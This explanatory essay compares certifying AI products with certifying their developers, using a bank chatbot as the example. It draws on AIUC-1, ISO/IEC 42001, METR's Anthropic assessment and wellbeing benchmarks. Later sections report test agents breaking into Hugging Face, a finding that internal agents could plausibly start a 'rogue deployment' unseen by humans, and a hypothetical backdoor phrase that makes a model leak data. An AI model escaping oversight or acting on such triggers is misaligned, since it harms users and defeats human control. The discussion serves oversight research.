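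Retesting a product when it changes can catch problems before they cause harm, but it is hard to decide which changes require a retest. EU law uses the concept of a "substantial modification" for this. AIUC's submission lists changes to the model, the instructions, the data, the tools, the agent's permissions and the customers it serves. A serious incident or a newly discovered capability would also count. AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided someone can show that the rest is unaffected. If the vendor updates a fee table, it could repeat only the questions about fees, but if it changes the model, it should repeat every test because it can't know which answers have changed.

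AIUC-1's requirements leave more to the vendor. Before releasing a change of model or a material change to the standing instructions, the vendor must test it internally and get a named person's approval, but the next outside test may be almost three months away. For other changes, the standard gives a 10% shift in evaluation results as an example of when approval is needed. That threshold is too loose for a product that is usually right. If the share of correct answers falls from 99% to 92%, the shift is under 10%, but customers get eight times as many wrong answers.

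The vendor also can't retest after a model change it doesn't know about. It could use a fixed version of the model, if the AI company offers one, or insist on a contract that requires advance notice of changes. The bank should ask the vendor to promise the same notice.

Continuous monitoring catches changes that nobody announced. Suppose a reviewer at the bank reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a day. She would find an average of 0.7 failures a week at the old failure rate and seven at the new one. If the bank investigates whenever she finds four or more in a week, it has a 92% chance of noticing the change in the first full week and would have a false alarm about once every three years. BSI's *AI Performance* (2025), a brochure for its testing service, advertises checks at software updates and monitoring for drift, which is a change in a model's performance over time.

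Monitoring works only if the reviewer can recognise a failure. She can check a fee against the fee table, but she may not notice that the chatbot is less helpful to customers with foreign names, because each conversation looks fine by itself. For agents, AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and human approvals instead of relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect the steps it took. These records can also provide evidence of outcomes, but keeping them means that more people read what customers told their bank.

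AIUC-1 combines several of these rules. A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. Each certificate covers named products and one version of the standard, which AIUC updates every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

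A good certificate for the bank's chatbot would name the model version, instructions and tools that the assessor tested. It would expire after a year, or sooner if the vendor missed a scheduled test or released a material change without retesting. If monitoring found more failures than the certificate allowed, the certifier would suspend the certificate until the vendor had fixed the problem and passed a new test. The certifier would also have to publish the certificate's current status in a register.

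## How does vouching for a product differ from vouching for its developer?

A certificate for a bank's chatbot covers the version the assessor tested. After that, the bank relies on the vendor to test changes, read complaints and fix the problems it finds. An assessor can vouch for those practices too, by examining the vendor instead of the chatbot.

| | Vouching for the product | Vouching for the developer |
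|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the chatbot, for a stated use | The policies, roles and procedures behind all the work in the agreed scope |
| Evidence | Test results, inspections, technical documents | Interviews, records, a sample of past decisions |
| Duration | Until a material change or an expiry date, such as 12 months under AIUC-1 | Usually three years for ISO/IEC 42001, with yearly checks |
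| Who relies on it | Buyers, users, market surveillance authorities | Business customers, investors, insurers, regulators |
| What it misses | Later versions, and harm that occurs before there is a product | Whether this chatbot works at this bank |

A mark on a product can rest on evidence about its developer. Nemko awards its AI Trust Mark to individual AI systems, but *Nemko's Trust Mark bridges the gap* (Fernández, 2025), a company presentation, describes an assessment that covers the processes behind a product and excludes direct testing. A buyer who sees the mark on a chatbot therefore learns mainly how its developer works.

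### Careful developers and sound products

A careful vendor is more likely to make a sound chatbot, but all four combinations can occur.

| | Sound chatbot | Unsound chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Careful vendor | The vendor tests each release against the current fee table and repairs two errors before launch. | The vendor follows all its procedures, but nobody thought to test broken English, and customers who write that way get wrong answers. |
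| Careless vendor | A two-person start-up keeps no records, but its chatbot only looks up fees in the bank's own table and passes every other question to a human. | The vendor skips its tests to meet a launch date. The chatbot tells customers it has blocked their stolen cards when it hasn't, and nobody reads the complaints. |

An auditor who examined only the companies would approve both careful vendors, including the one whose chatbot fails customers with poor English. A good laboratory that tested only the chatbots would approve the start-up's. But a year later, the start-up's chatbot might be worse than the one that fails those customers now. The careful vendor will probably notice the problem from customer complaints and fix it, while the start-up could easily break its chatbot the first time the bank asks for it to handle mortgage advice.

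Some invented figures show how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose 60% of vendors are careful and the rest are careless, and that 90% of careful vendors' chatbots are sound, compared with 50% of careless vendors' chatbots. A bank that picks a vendor at random has a 74% chance of getting a sound chatbot. If it learns that the vendor is careful, the chance rises to 90%.

Now suppose a product test passes 95% of sound chatbots and 20% of unsound ones. A pass alone raises the chance that a chatbot is sound from 74% to 93%, and a pass for a careful vendor's chatbot raises it to 98%. The developer certificate is useful here only because careful vendors make sound chatbots more often than other vendors do.

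### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a vendor first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving outsiders a way to report harm. The vendor can leave out a control if it explains why. It must also audit itself regularly, and its top managers must review the results.

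The certifier's auditor reads the documents first, then interviews staff and traces a sample of decisions through the files. She might pick the chatbot's March release and ask for its impact assessment, its test record and the name of the person who approved it. If the vendor's procedure requires a test and nobody can find the record, she reports a nonconformity, which the vendor has to correct.

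Suppose the auditor finds the record, and it shows that the chatbot got 12% of fees wrong. The vendor had set its own limit at 15%, and a manager gave reasons for accepting that risk. The auditor may think the limit is far too high, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. She might also have sampled a different product, or the vendor might have left the chatbot out of scope. The certificate is therefore not direct evidence about any one product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain more broadly that such certificates cover process rather than outcomes.

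Measuring a product requires different standards from those used to assess its developer. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates standards that set requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, from standardised assessment procedures. Its examples of these procedures include ISO/IEC TS 4213, which specifies how to measure the performance of systems that sort items into categories.

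ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems, forbids a certified company to put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product is certified. A vendor that prints its ISO/IEC 42001 badge beside the chatbot's name is probably breaking those rules. The bank should ask for the certificate and read its scope.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. An auditor experienced in factories might check that the vendor had filed a test report without noticing that the test was worthless. The standard therefore adds to the general rules that audit teams must understand AI and its particular risks, and that certifiers must allow enough time for an audit, given the organisation's role and the complexity of its AI. A competent auditor would ask why the vendor had tested this year's chatbot only on last year's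 questions. She would still be auditing the vendor, however, and the standard does not require her to put questions to the chatbot.

### Japan's shorter certificate

A small company may not know where to begin. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, describe firms that are unsure which standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry association, created C certification for companies in this position. The C stands for "core", and the scheme has four criteria:

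- The company knows which AI it uses.
- It has set up an organisation to deal with AI risks.
- It assesses those risks.
- It acts on what it finds.

JDLA's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, explains the scheme in *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, a sponsored interview in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, on a Japanese business magazine's website. He worries about AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge and connect to its internal systems. The first criterion addresses this, and applying it at the bank might reveal that one branch has been pasting customers' letters into a free chatbot.

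JDLA certifies a whole legal entity, so its certificate gives even less information about a particular product than a certificate with a narrow scope. The scheme also leaves out the internal audits and management reviews that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A company could meet all four criteria and then let its list of AI tools go out of date within months, without anyone inside the company having to check.

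An applicant first gets help from a registered consultancy, then applies to JDLA for review. The consultancies are JDLA members, so JDLA judges companies that its own members have coached. A buyer could reasonably ask how JDLA keeps its reviews independent of that coaching.

Matsuo argues that the certificate also helps after an accident, because the company can first show that it knew what AI it was using and had controls in place, and then explain what went wrong. This does benefit the company, but a customer who lost money would want to know why the controls failed.

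### Companies' own programmes

Many large developers run responsible-AI programmes without seeking certification for them. A typical programme has written principles, staff training, and a committee that reviews sensitive projects before release. Such a programme can change many products at once. When Microsoft revised its Responsible AI Standard in 2022, it announced that it would withdraw features that were supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces. A product assessor could have refused to certify one application with those features, but Microsoft could stop offering them to new customers everywhere.

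A company can also abandon its own rules. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a journalist's newsletter, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI but took up defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026. A buyer who had relied on the earlier policies would have been misled about the companies' later conduct, whether or not the change was right. In ISO/IEC's terms, such a policy is a first-party declaration, and the bank should check its date and whether anyone outside the company can tell when it changes.

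### Safety frameworks

Companies that train the most capable models, often called frontier developers, usually also publish a safety framework. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It tests its models against the threshold and specifies which safeguards must be in place before it releases or continues developing a model that crosses it.

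The strictest safeguard an AI company can adopt is to pause. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for an index of AI companies' safety practices, told Krishan that Anthropic's framework once committed the company to pause unilaterally if it crossed certain thresholds. Under the newest version, the company would only consider pausing if competitors do the same. Nong said that OpenAI attached similar conditions and that Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges entirely.

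One argument for letting a developer pledge to pause only if its competitors do too is that a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. But an outsider can more easily check a promise to pause at a stated threshold than one that depends on what several competitors do. A conditional pledge also gives no protection if the competitors carry on.

Two sets of rules now call for such frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can sign it as one way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a law that took effect in January 2026.

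| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Framework | Follow it, update it and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
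| New models | Report on risks and safeguards to the AI Office | Publish a transparency report |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used them |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A product certificate would not cover those risks, because a model used internally may not be part of any product on sale.

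Neither set of rules does much to protect the bank's customers. SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, so quoting the wrong overdraft fee to ten thousand people would not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that SB 53 also leaves out harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence, and that the EU code covers them only partly.

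### Grading developers from outside

Outsiders can also grade a developer that hasn't asked for an assessment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the American scale, where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

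Anthropic's score of 2.66 earned a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7. Grades varied much more between areas, which a single letter doesn't show. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, but the best for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very advanced AI under human control, was a D+. A buyer worried about existential safety would learn little from the overall grade.

The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains. They could therefore compare companies that would never have agreed to an audit. But a company's rating may depend partly on how much it publishes about its procedures and how well it describes them, not just on how good they are. As eWeek points out, the index is more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves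 than for ranking products.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, had much better access when it studied Anthropic in 2026. Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

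METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. If AI helps build better AI, capabilities may improve faster than a company can develop safeguards. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

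METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

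The assessment still reached conclusions that a company would be unlikely to publish about itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR judged Anthropic's public August risk report to have understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

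METR doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies let it use their models for free. This removes the usual worry about companies paying for their own assessments, but METR can return only if the company invites it, so a developer that disliked the findings could choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to turn such reviews into regular audits. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has verified rather than taken on trust.

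| Level | Time | Rough cost | What the auditor can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy work and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas it didn't sample |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
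| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At the first level, the auditor tests one system through the same kind of connection customers use, with some extra access, and mostly believes what the company says. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

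METR's assessment of Anthropic was similar in length and access to a second-level audit, but it covered only one question. A second-level audit would also examine areas such as security and release decisions.

Proponents of auditing the whole company argue mainly that an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the developer. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has far more permissions. The company may change a filter the week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Or the company may protect its customer-facing service well but its model files badly, so that a thief can run the model without the safeguards.

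These are good reasons, though some of the paper's many authors work for METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, which assess AI companies or products and could gain business from the proposal. The best argument for caution is the paper's own example of Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after their financial auditors failed to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues also warn about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are very few frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client could lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have someone other than the audited company pay at the third level.

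### What the vendor cannot inspect

The vendor of the bank's chatbot depends on how someone else trained the frontier model it licenses. The vendor can put thousands of questions to the model, but it can't examine the training data, interview the people who approved the release or find out who has access to the model's files. If a saboteur had trained the model to reveal customers' data when a prompt contains one rare phrase, ordinary tests would almost certainly not include that phrase.

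Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model or system underneath. Few products could meet this condition today. A product certifier can at least state which facts about the model it verified and which it accepted from the model's developer. Otherwise, a bank relying on the certificate may think the certifier checked something that only the developer has seen.

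The bank benefits from evidence about the developer even if it never reads an audit report. One thorough assessment of a widely used model can serve thousands of products whose sellers lack the access to repeat it. But any flaw the assessor misses will be in all those products.

### Harm before there is a product

A product certifier starts work when there is a product, or at least a design for one, but a developer's internal tests can themselves harm other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

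Models under test at other AI companies also entered real outside systems in 2026. A certificate for a finished chatbot would not have prevented any of this. An auditor of the developer could have asked who checks that a test environment is closed, who watches the agents and how quickly someone can stop them. Risks can also come from models that a company uses only for its own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing.

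No one would have foreseen the break-in from the developer's grade either, since OpenAI had the second-highest score in the July index. The mismatch is weak evidence against the index, because companies that run more dangerous tests have more chances to fail, and companies that disclose their failures look worse than those that stay silent. But a buyer shouldn't read a high rank as a sign that a developer has its own tests under control.

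### Good procedures and a bad deployment

A developer can also follow its own rules without knowing how customers use its model. Krishan discusses press reports that linked Anthropic's Claude to a 2026 American strike in Iran, which hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. What part the model played, if any, has not been publicly established. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he didn't know how the military had used it, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

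Nong objects that those red lines concern kinds of use rather than results. A model could make a fatal mistake in a permitted use without breaking the policy, and an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its policy would find nothing wrong. Somebody also has to examine the system in which the military used the model, including what the human decision-makers could see and how much time they had.

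The stakes at the bank are much lower, but its compliance officer faces the same problem. The AI company may have passed an outside audit, and the vendor may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the chatbot. If a bank employee uploads last year's fee table, customers will get wrong answers even though both companies did their jobs. To find that mistake, someone has to ask the chatbot on the bank's website what an overdraft costs.

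## Can a certificate show that a product does good?

Suppose a bank tests its chatbot and finds that it gives the right overdraft fee, keeps customers' data private, and passes customers to a human when they ask. The bank can then be fairly confident that the chatbot does little harm. But customers may be no better off than when they phoned the bank, and certifiers rarely check whether the chatbot has improved things for them.

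Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high, a company should have to show that its AI benefits people, and that independent certifiers should start verifying the evidence.

### Ten schemes without evidence of benefit

Their argument depends on a distinction between responsible and trustworthy AI. A company practises responsible AI through internal steps such as reviewing risks, consulting an ethics board or testing a model before release. An AI system is trustworthy, in their sense, only if outsiders can verify that its effects on people are safe, fair and beneficial, and can keep verifying this while the system is in use.

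They compare this to buying a car. A sensible buyer relies on independent tests rather than the dealer's word that the car is safe, and people keep track of accidents once the model is on the road. The comparison is a good argument for outside testing but a weaker one for requiring that a product do good, because nobody certifies that a car improves its owner's life. Medicines are a closer precedent, since regulators generally won't approve a new drug until trials have shown that it works.

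To see whether anyone already certifies benefit, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments, including laws, standards, labels and a technical benchmark. They rated each one "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. Some of the ratings are below.

| Instrument | Impact | Measurement | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
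| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | None | Strong | Partial | None |

Of the ten instruments, eight covered impact partially and none covered it strongly. None requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A vendor could therefore comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act while selling a chatbot that does not help its users.

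Anyone can confirm that finding by reading the requirements. The ratings are less reliable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention eight dimensions but show seven, and they rate ISO/IEC 42001 as providing no market signal, although vendors advertise that certificate to win customers.

### The proposal and its critics

They propose tiered certification. The entry tier would use evidence that responsible companies already collect, and each higher tier would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. One model is medicine, which ranks evidence from expert opinion through observational studies to randomised trials and systematic reviews. Another is LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings, in which a building can reach a level without doing well on everything. For the bank's chatbot, the entry tier might require accuracy tests and complaint records, the middle tier a comparison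 of customers' experience before and after launch, and the top tier a randomised trial.

The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, has an interest in its conclusion. Catherine Feldman, who co-wrote the paper, founded the council. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she also leads a project to develop AI certifications that raise the bar from "do no harm" to "benefits humanity". Her position is a reason to look closely at how the paper answers objections, though it doesn't make the gap any less real.

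One objection is that companies can't yet measure what such a certificate would require. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI companies already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers would only need to standardise and verify. That is a fair answer for the entry tier. But these records mostly cover harms and how models behave in tests, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves criticise the lack of a mature, widely used set of measures for benefit. The higher tiers therefore depend on measures that people have yet to agree on.

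Another objection is that legislatures should set the requirements. The reply is that law moves slowly and sets a minimum, while certification can give buyers a signal in the meantime. The paper cites a Connecticut law of June 2026, which creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems, as evidence that policymakers see the need. However, the state defines the programme's objectives, which concern safety and governance, so the law is a good precedent for private verification but not for letting private bodies decide what counts as a benefit.

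### Compared with what?

Even with agreed measures, it is hard to tell which effects the product caused. Suppose monthly complaints to the bank fall from 500 to 400 after the chatbot's launch. The bank may have cut its overdraft fee the same month, or customers may have given up complaining because they couldn't reach a human.

A randomised trial would deal with the first problem. The bank could send some customers to the chatbot and others to the telephone line, then ask everyone a week later whether they had solved their problem. If 80% succeed by phone and 82% with the chatbot, the bank needs about 6,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true gain is only half a percentage point, it needs about 100,000 in each group.

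The result also depends on what the product is compared with. A chatbot may look excellent compared with a telephone line that has a fifty-minute queue, but poor compared with a well-staffed one. If the bank then dismisses its telephone staff because the chatbot did well, customers who need a human will be worse off than they were during the trial.

A product can also benefit its users on average while harming some of them. Suppose the chatbot saves 90% of customers five minutes each and delays the other 10% by half an hour. The average customer gains a minute and a half, but the people who lose time may be the same ones on every visit, such as customers who write poor English.

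A certifier could still vouch for a narrow claim, for example that in a three-month trial at one bank, 82% of customers who used the chatbot solved their problem, compared with 80% of those who phoned. The certificate should also give the results for the groups most likely to be worse off with the chatbot. To make the same claim about ten other banks, a vendor would need more trials or a good reason to expect the same result.

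### Three meanings of "beneficial"

Solving a problem with someone's bank account is uncontroversially good. Designers who want to do more than that need a theory of what is good for people, and three theories have been particularly influential.

Engineers have gone furthest in assessing **wellbeing**. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020) describe IEEE 7010 as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical effects of AI. It recommends how to assess AI's effects on human wellbeing. IEEE (2020) bases it on existing wellbeing indices and consultation with stakeholders. The indicators are meant to capture effects that IEEE thinks economic measures such as GDP miss, including effects on the environment and on mental and physical health. IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", IEEE's term for advice rather than mandatory requirements, so a certifier would have to add a pass mark.

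Many wellbeing indicators were designed to compare countries and are too coarse to judge one product well. For example, a common survey question asks people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and answers typically vary by about two points from person to person. If a good bank chatbot raised satisfaction by a hundredth of a point, a trial would need more than 600,000 people in each group to detect it. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which continues the work on IEEE 7010, aims to "provably align" AI with greater human wellbeing. For most products, that proof would have to come from measures more closely tied to what the product does.

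**Capabilities** are what people are actually able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach partly because people who have little often learn to be content with it, so their satisfaction can be a poor measure of how well off they are. Similarly, a customer who doesn't know she can dispute a fee may be happy with a chatbot that never tells her. Sen also stressed that the same resource gives different people different capabilities, so a chatbot that helps a fluent reader may be useless to someone who reads with difficulty.

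An assessor could give 100 customers, including poor readers, a practice account with a wrongly charged fee, and count how many get the money back. This test measures what customers can do, whether or not they enjoyed the conversation. Deciding which capabilities matter is harder. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health, practical reason and play, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion.

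In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks what habits people form as they live with a technology. She describes twelve **virtues**, or good traits of character, that they will need, such as honesty, self-control and care. A chatbot that offers a customer an instant loan whenever she runs short of money might weaken her self-control over several years, even if she is grateful each time. A 12-month certificate would expire long before anyone could measure that effect.

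### Five patterns from Catholic teaching

In *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?*, Lad, Conwill and Scheirer (2026) tried to turn a tradition of virtue into designs for language models. They started from six principles of Catholic Social Teaching, the Church's doctrine on society, including the dignity of the person, solidarity and care for creation. Their method has the same three kinds of investigation as value sensitive design. They worked out what each principle means for language models, then looked for features of existing models that uphold or violate it. From these they drafted seven design patterns, or reusable solutions to common design problems, and kept five.

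They then interviewed 13 people with technical backgrounds, without telling them which virtues the patterns served. Each person judged whether a pattern would do more good than harm. The score is the number of positive answers minus the number of negative ones, divided by 13.

| Pattern | Main idea | Positive | Ambivalent | Negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights Reinforcement | Ethical guardrails on answers | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
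| Anti-Anthropomorphic AI | A chatbot that seems less human | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Power in the Parameters | Users can adjust the model's settings | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Cross-Lingual Consistency | Equally good answers in every language | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Careful Context | Less text in the model's working memory, to save energy | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.46 |

Eleven of the 13 participants were Catholic and the other two were Protestant, so the scores are weak evidence of broad approval. The three researchers disclose that they are Catholic too. The scores are also based on what technologists expect, since nobody built the patterns or tried them on users, and some of those expectations could be wrong. One participant suspected that reminding people they are talking to a computer might make them trust it more.

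Participants' doubts are more informative than the scores. Several worried that the patterns would impose the language or customs of a dominant culture, a theme Lad and colleagues call "one size fits none". Another participant pointed out that a police investigator may have good reason to ask about things a guardrail would block.

Still, a person doesn't need to be Catholic to want good answers in Hindi or a chatbot that uses less electricity. A certifier could adopt those two patterns and defend them with reasons that most people accept. Such reasons would be much harder to find for a requirement that depended on the Church's view of the family.

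### Scoring chatbots for humane behaviour

*Positive AI* (2023) suggested a less direct way to make AI good for people. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, so a benchmark for wellbeing might push them to improve low scores. Several wellbeing benchmarks now exist, and the makers of one want to turn it into a certificate.

HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, an American company founded in 2024. According to Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, HumaneBench scores answers against eight principles, including respecting users' attention, enabling meaningful choices and fostering healthy relationships. The researchers put 800 scenarios to 15 models. In one scenario, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. Each model answered under its normal settings, then with instructions to put the principles first, and then with instructions to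 disregard them.

Under normal settings, all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria. When instructed to disregard people's wellbeing, about two-thirds became actively harmful, and only four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, kept behaving well. This test is useful to the bank because a vendor can write such instructions. If the vendor wanted longer conversations, a chatbot built on an easily steered model might flatter customers to prolong them.

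The company that makes HumaneBench plans a "Humane AI" certification that developers could earn and users could look for. Literal Humans, which published a conversation with the benchmark's makers, reports that the software company Storytell.ai already uses it to check how its product treats people. But HumaneBench scores only what a model writes, not how the writing affects people. For example, no teenager took part, so nobody knows whether a high-scoring answer would persuade one who is skipping meals to eat.

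In a much larger project, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 measures of behaviour. They wrote three scenarios for each measure, each with a teenager and an adult version, and ran them on ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. One language model played the user for six turns, and another judged the result.

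The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for good behaviour, and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harmful behaviour. They did well at explaining legal problems and supporting creative work, but badly at leaving decisions to users, and they almost always invited the user to continue the conversation. The simulated users pressed the models to fail, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use.

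Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test for supporting users' agency doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. Some tests may also be faulty. Every model failed every time on one set of measures, about intruding on users' planning, and the researchers want to recheck the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

Experts also disagreed when several of them judged the same conversations on four of the HumaneBench measures. Agreement was lowest on the measure of helping people learn step by step, where two reviewers gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. A certifier that used this measure might pass or fail a product depending on which expert it asked.

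### A measured effect on people

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire on what matters to them.

Everyone worked through the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 participants used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text that the same models had helped write. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

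The conversations shifted people's priorities towards their own interests, relative to their concern for others and for tradition. Compared with the group that read the text, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6, which are small to medium effects. Most of the change came from people giving more weight to success and influence, and their concern for others barely fell. By the third dilemma, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

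Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the conversations caused the shift, but it doesn't show how. People who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the task than people who read, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift. The researchers didn't score which course of action people recommended, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice. The study used strangers' dilemmas, and Rahman and colleagues point out that the effect could be larger when people discuss their own lives.

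The experiment is encouraging for outcome certification because participants typically finished in half an hour, so a certifier could realistically run similar tests of a product's short-term effects. A satisfaction survey would be cheaper, but it wouldn't have shown how far participants' priorities moved. Participants liked all three chatbots, and how much they liked them didn't predict the size of the change.

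But the result doesn't show whether the chatbots did good. Taking personal ambitions more seriously for an hour might help someone who always gives in to her family, but it might not help someone who neglects his. A certifier would have to decide which direction of change counts as an improvement, or whether any change is a fault.

### Whose idea of a good life?

A certifier can test whether a chatbot quotes the right fee without a theory of the good life, because everyone who asks about a fee wants the right answer. People disagree much more about how independent, ambitious or sociable a person should be. Critics can fairly object that a certifier who judges products on these traits imposes its ideals on everyone else.

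In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a secure job against a better one far from family. The model offered questions and a way to compare the jobs, but the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer. The model replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model made a choice that belonged to the user. But the user had asked the model to choose, and many people would rather get a blunt recommendation from someone they trust than a list of considerations. A benchmark that penalises the recommendation favours a particular ideal of independent thinking.

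Defenders can answer that certification is voluntary, so people who reject the certifier's ideals can ignore the mark. This answer works for an app that someone chooses for herself, but it is weaker if buyers, investors and insurers build certification into their rules, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope. If public agencies bought only certified chatbots, citizens who disagreed with the certifier would have to use them anyway.

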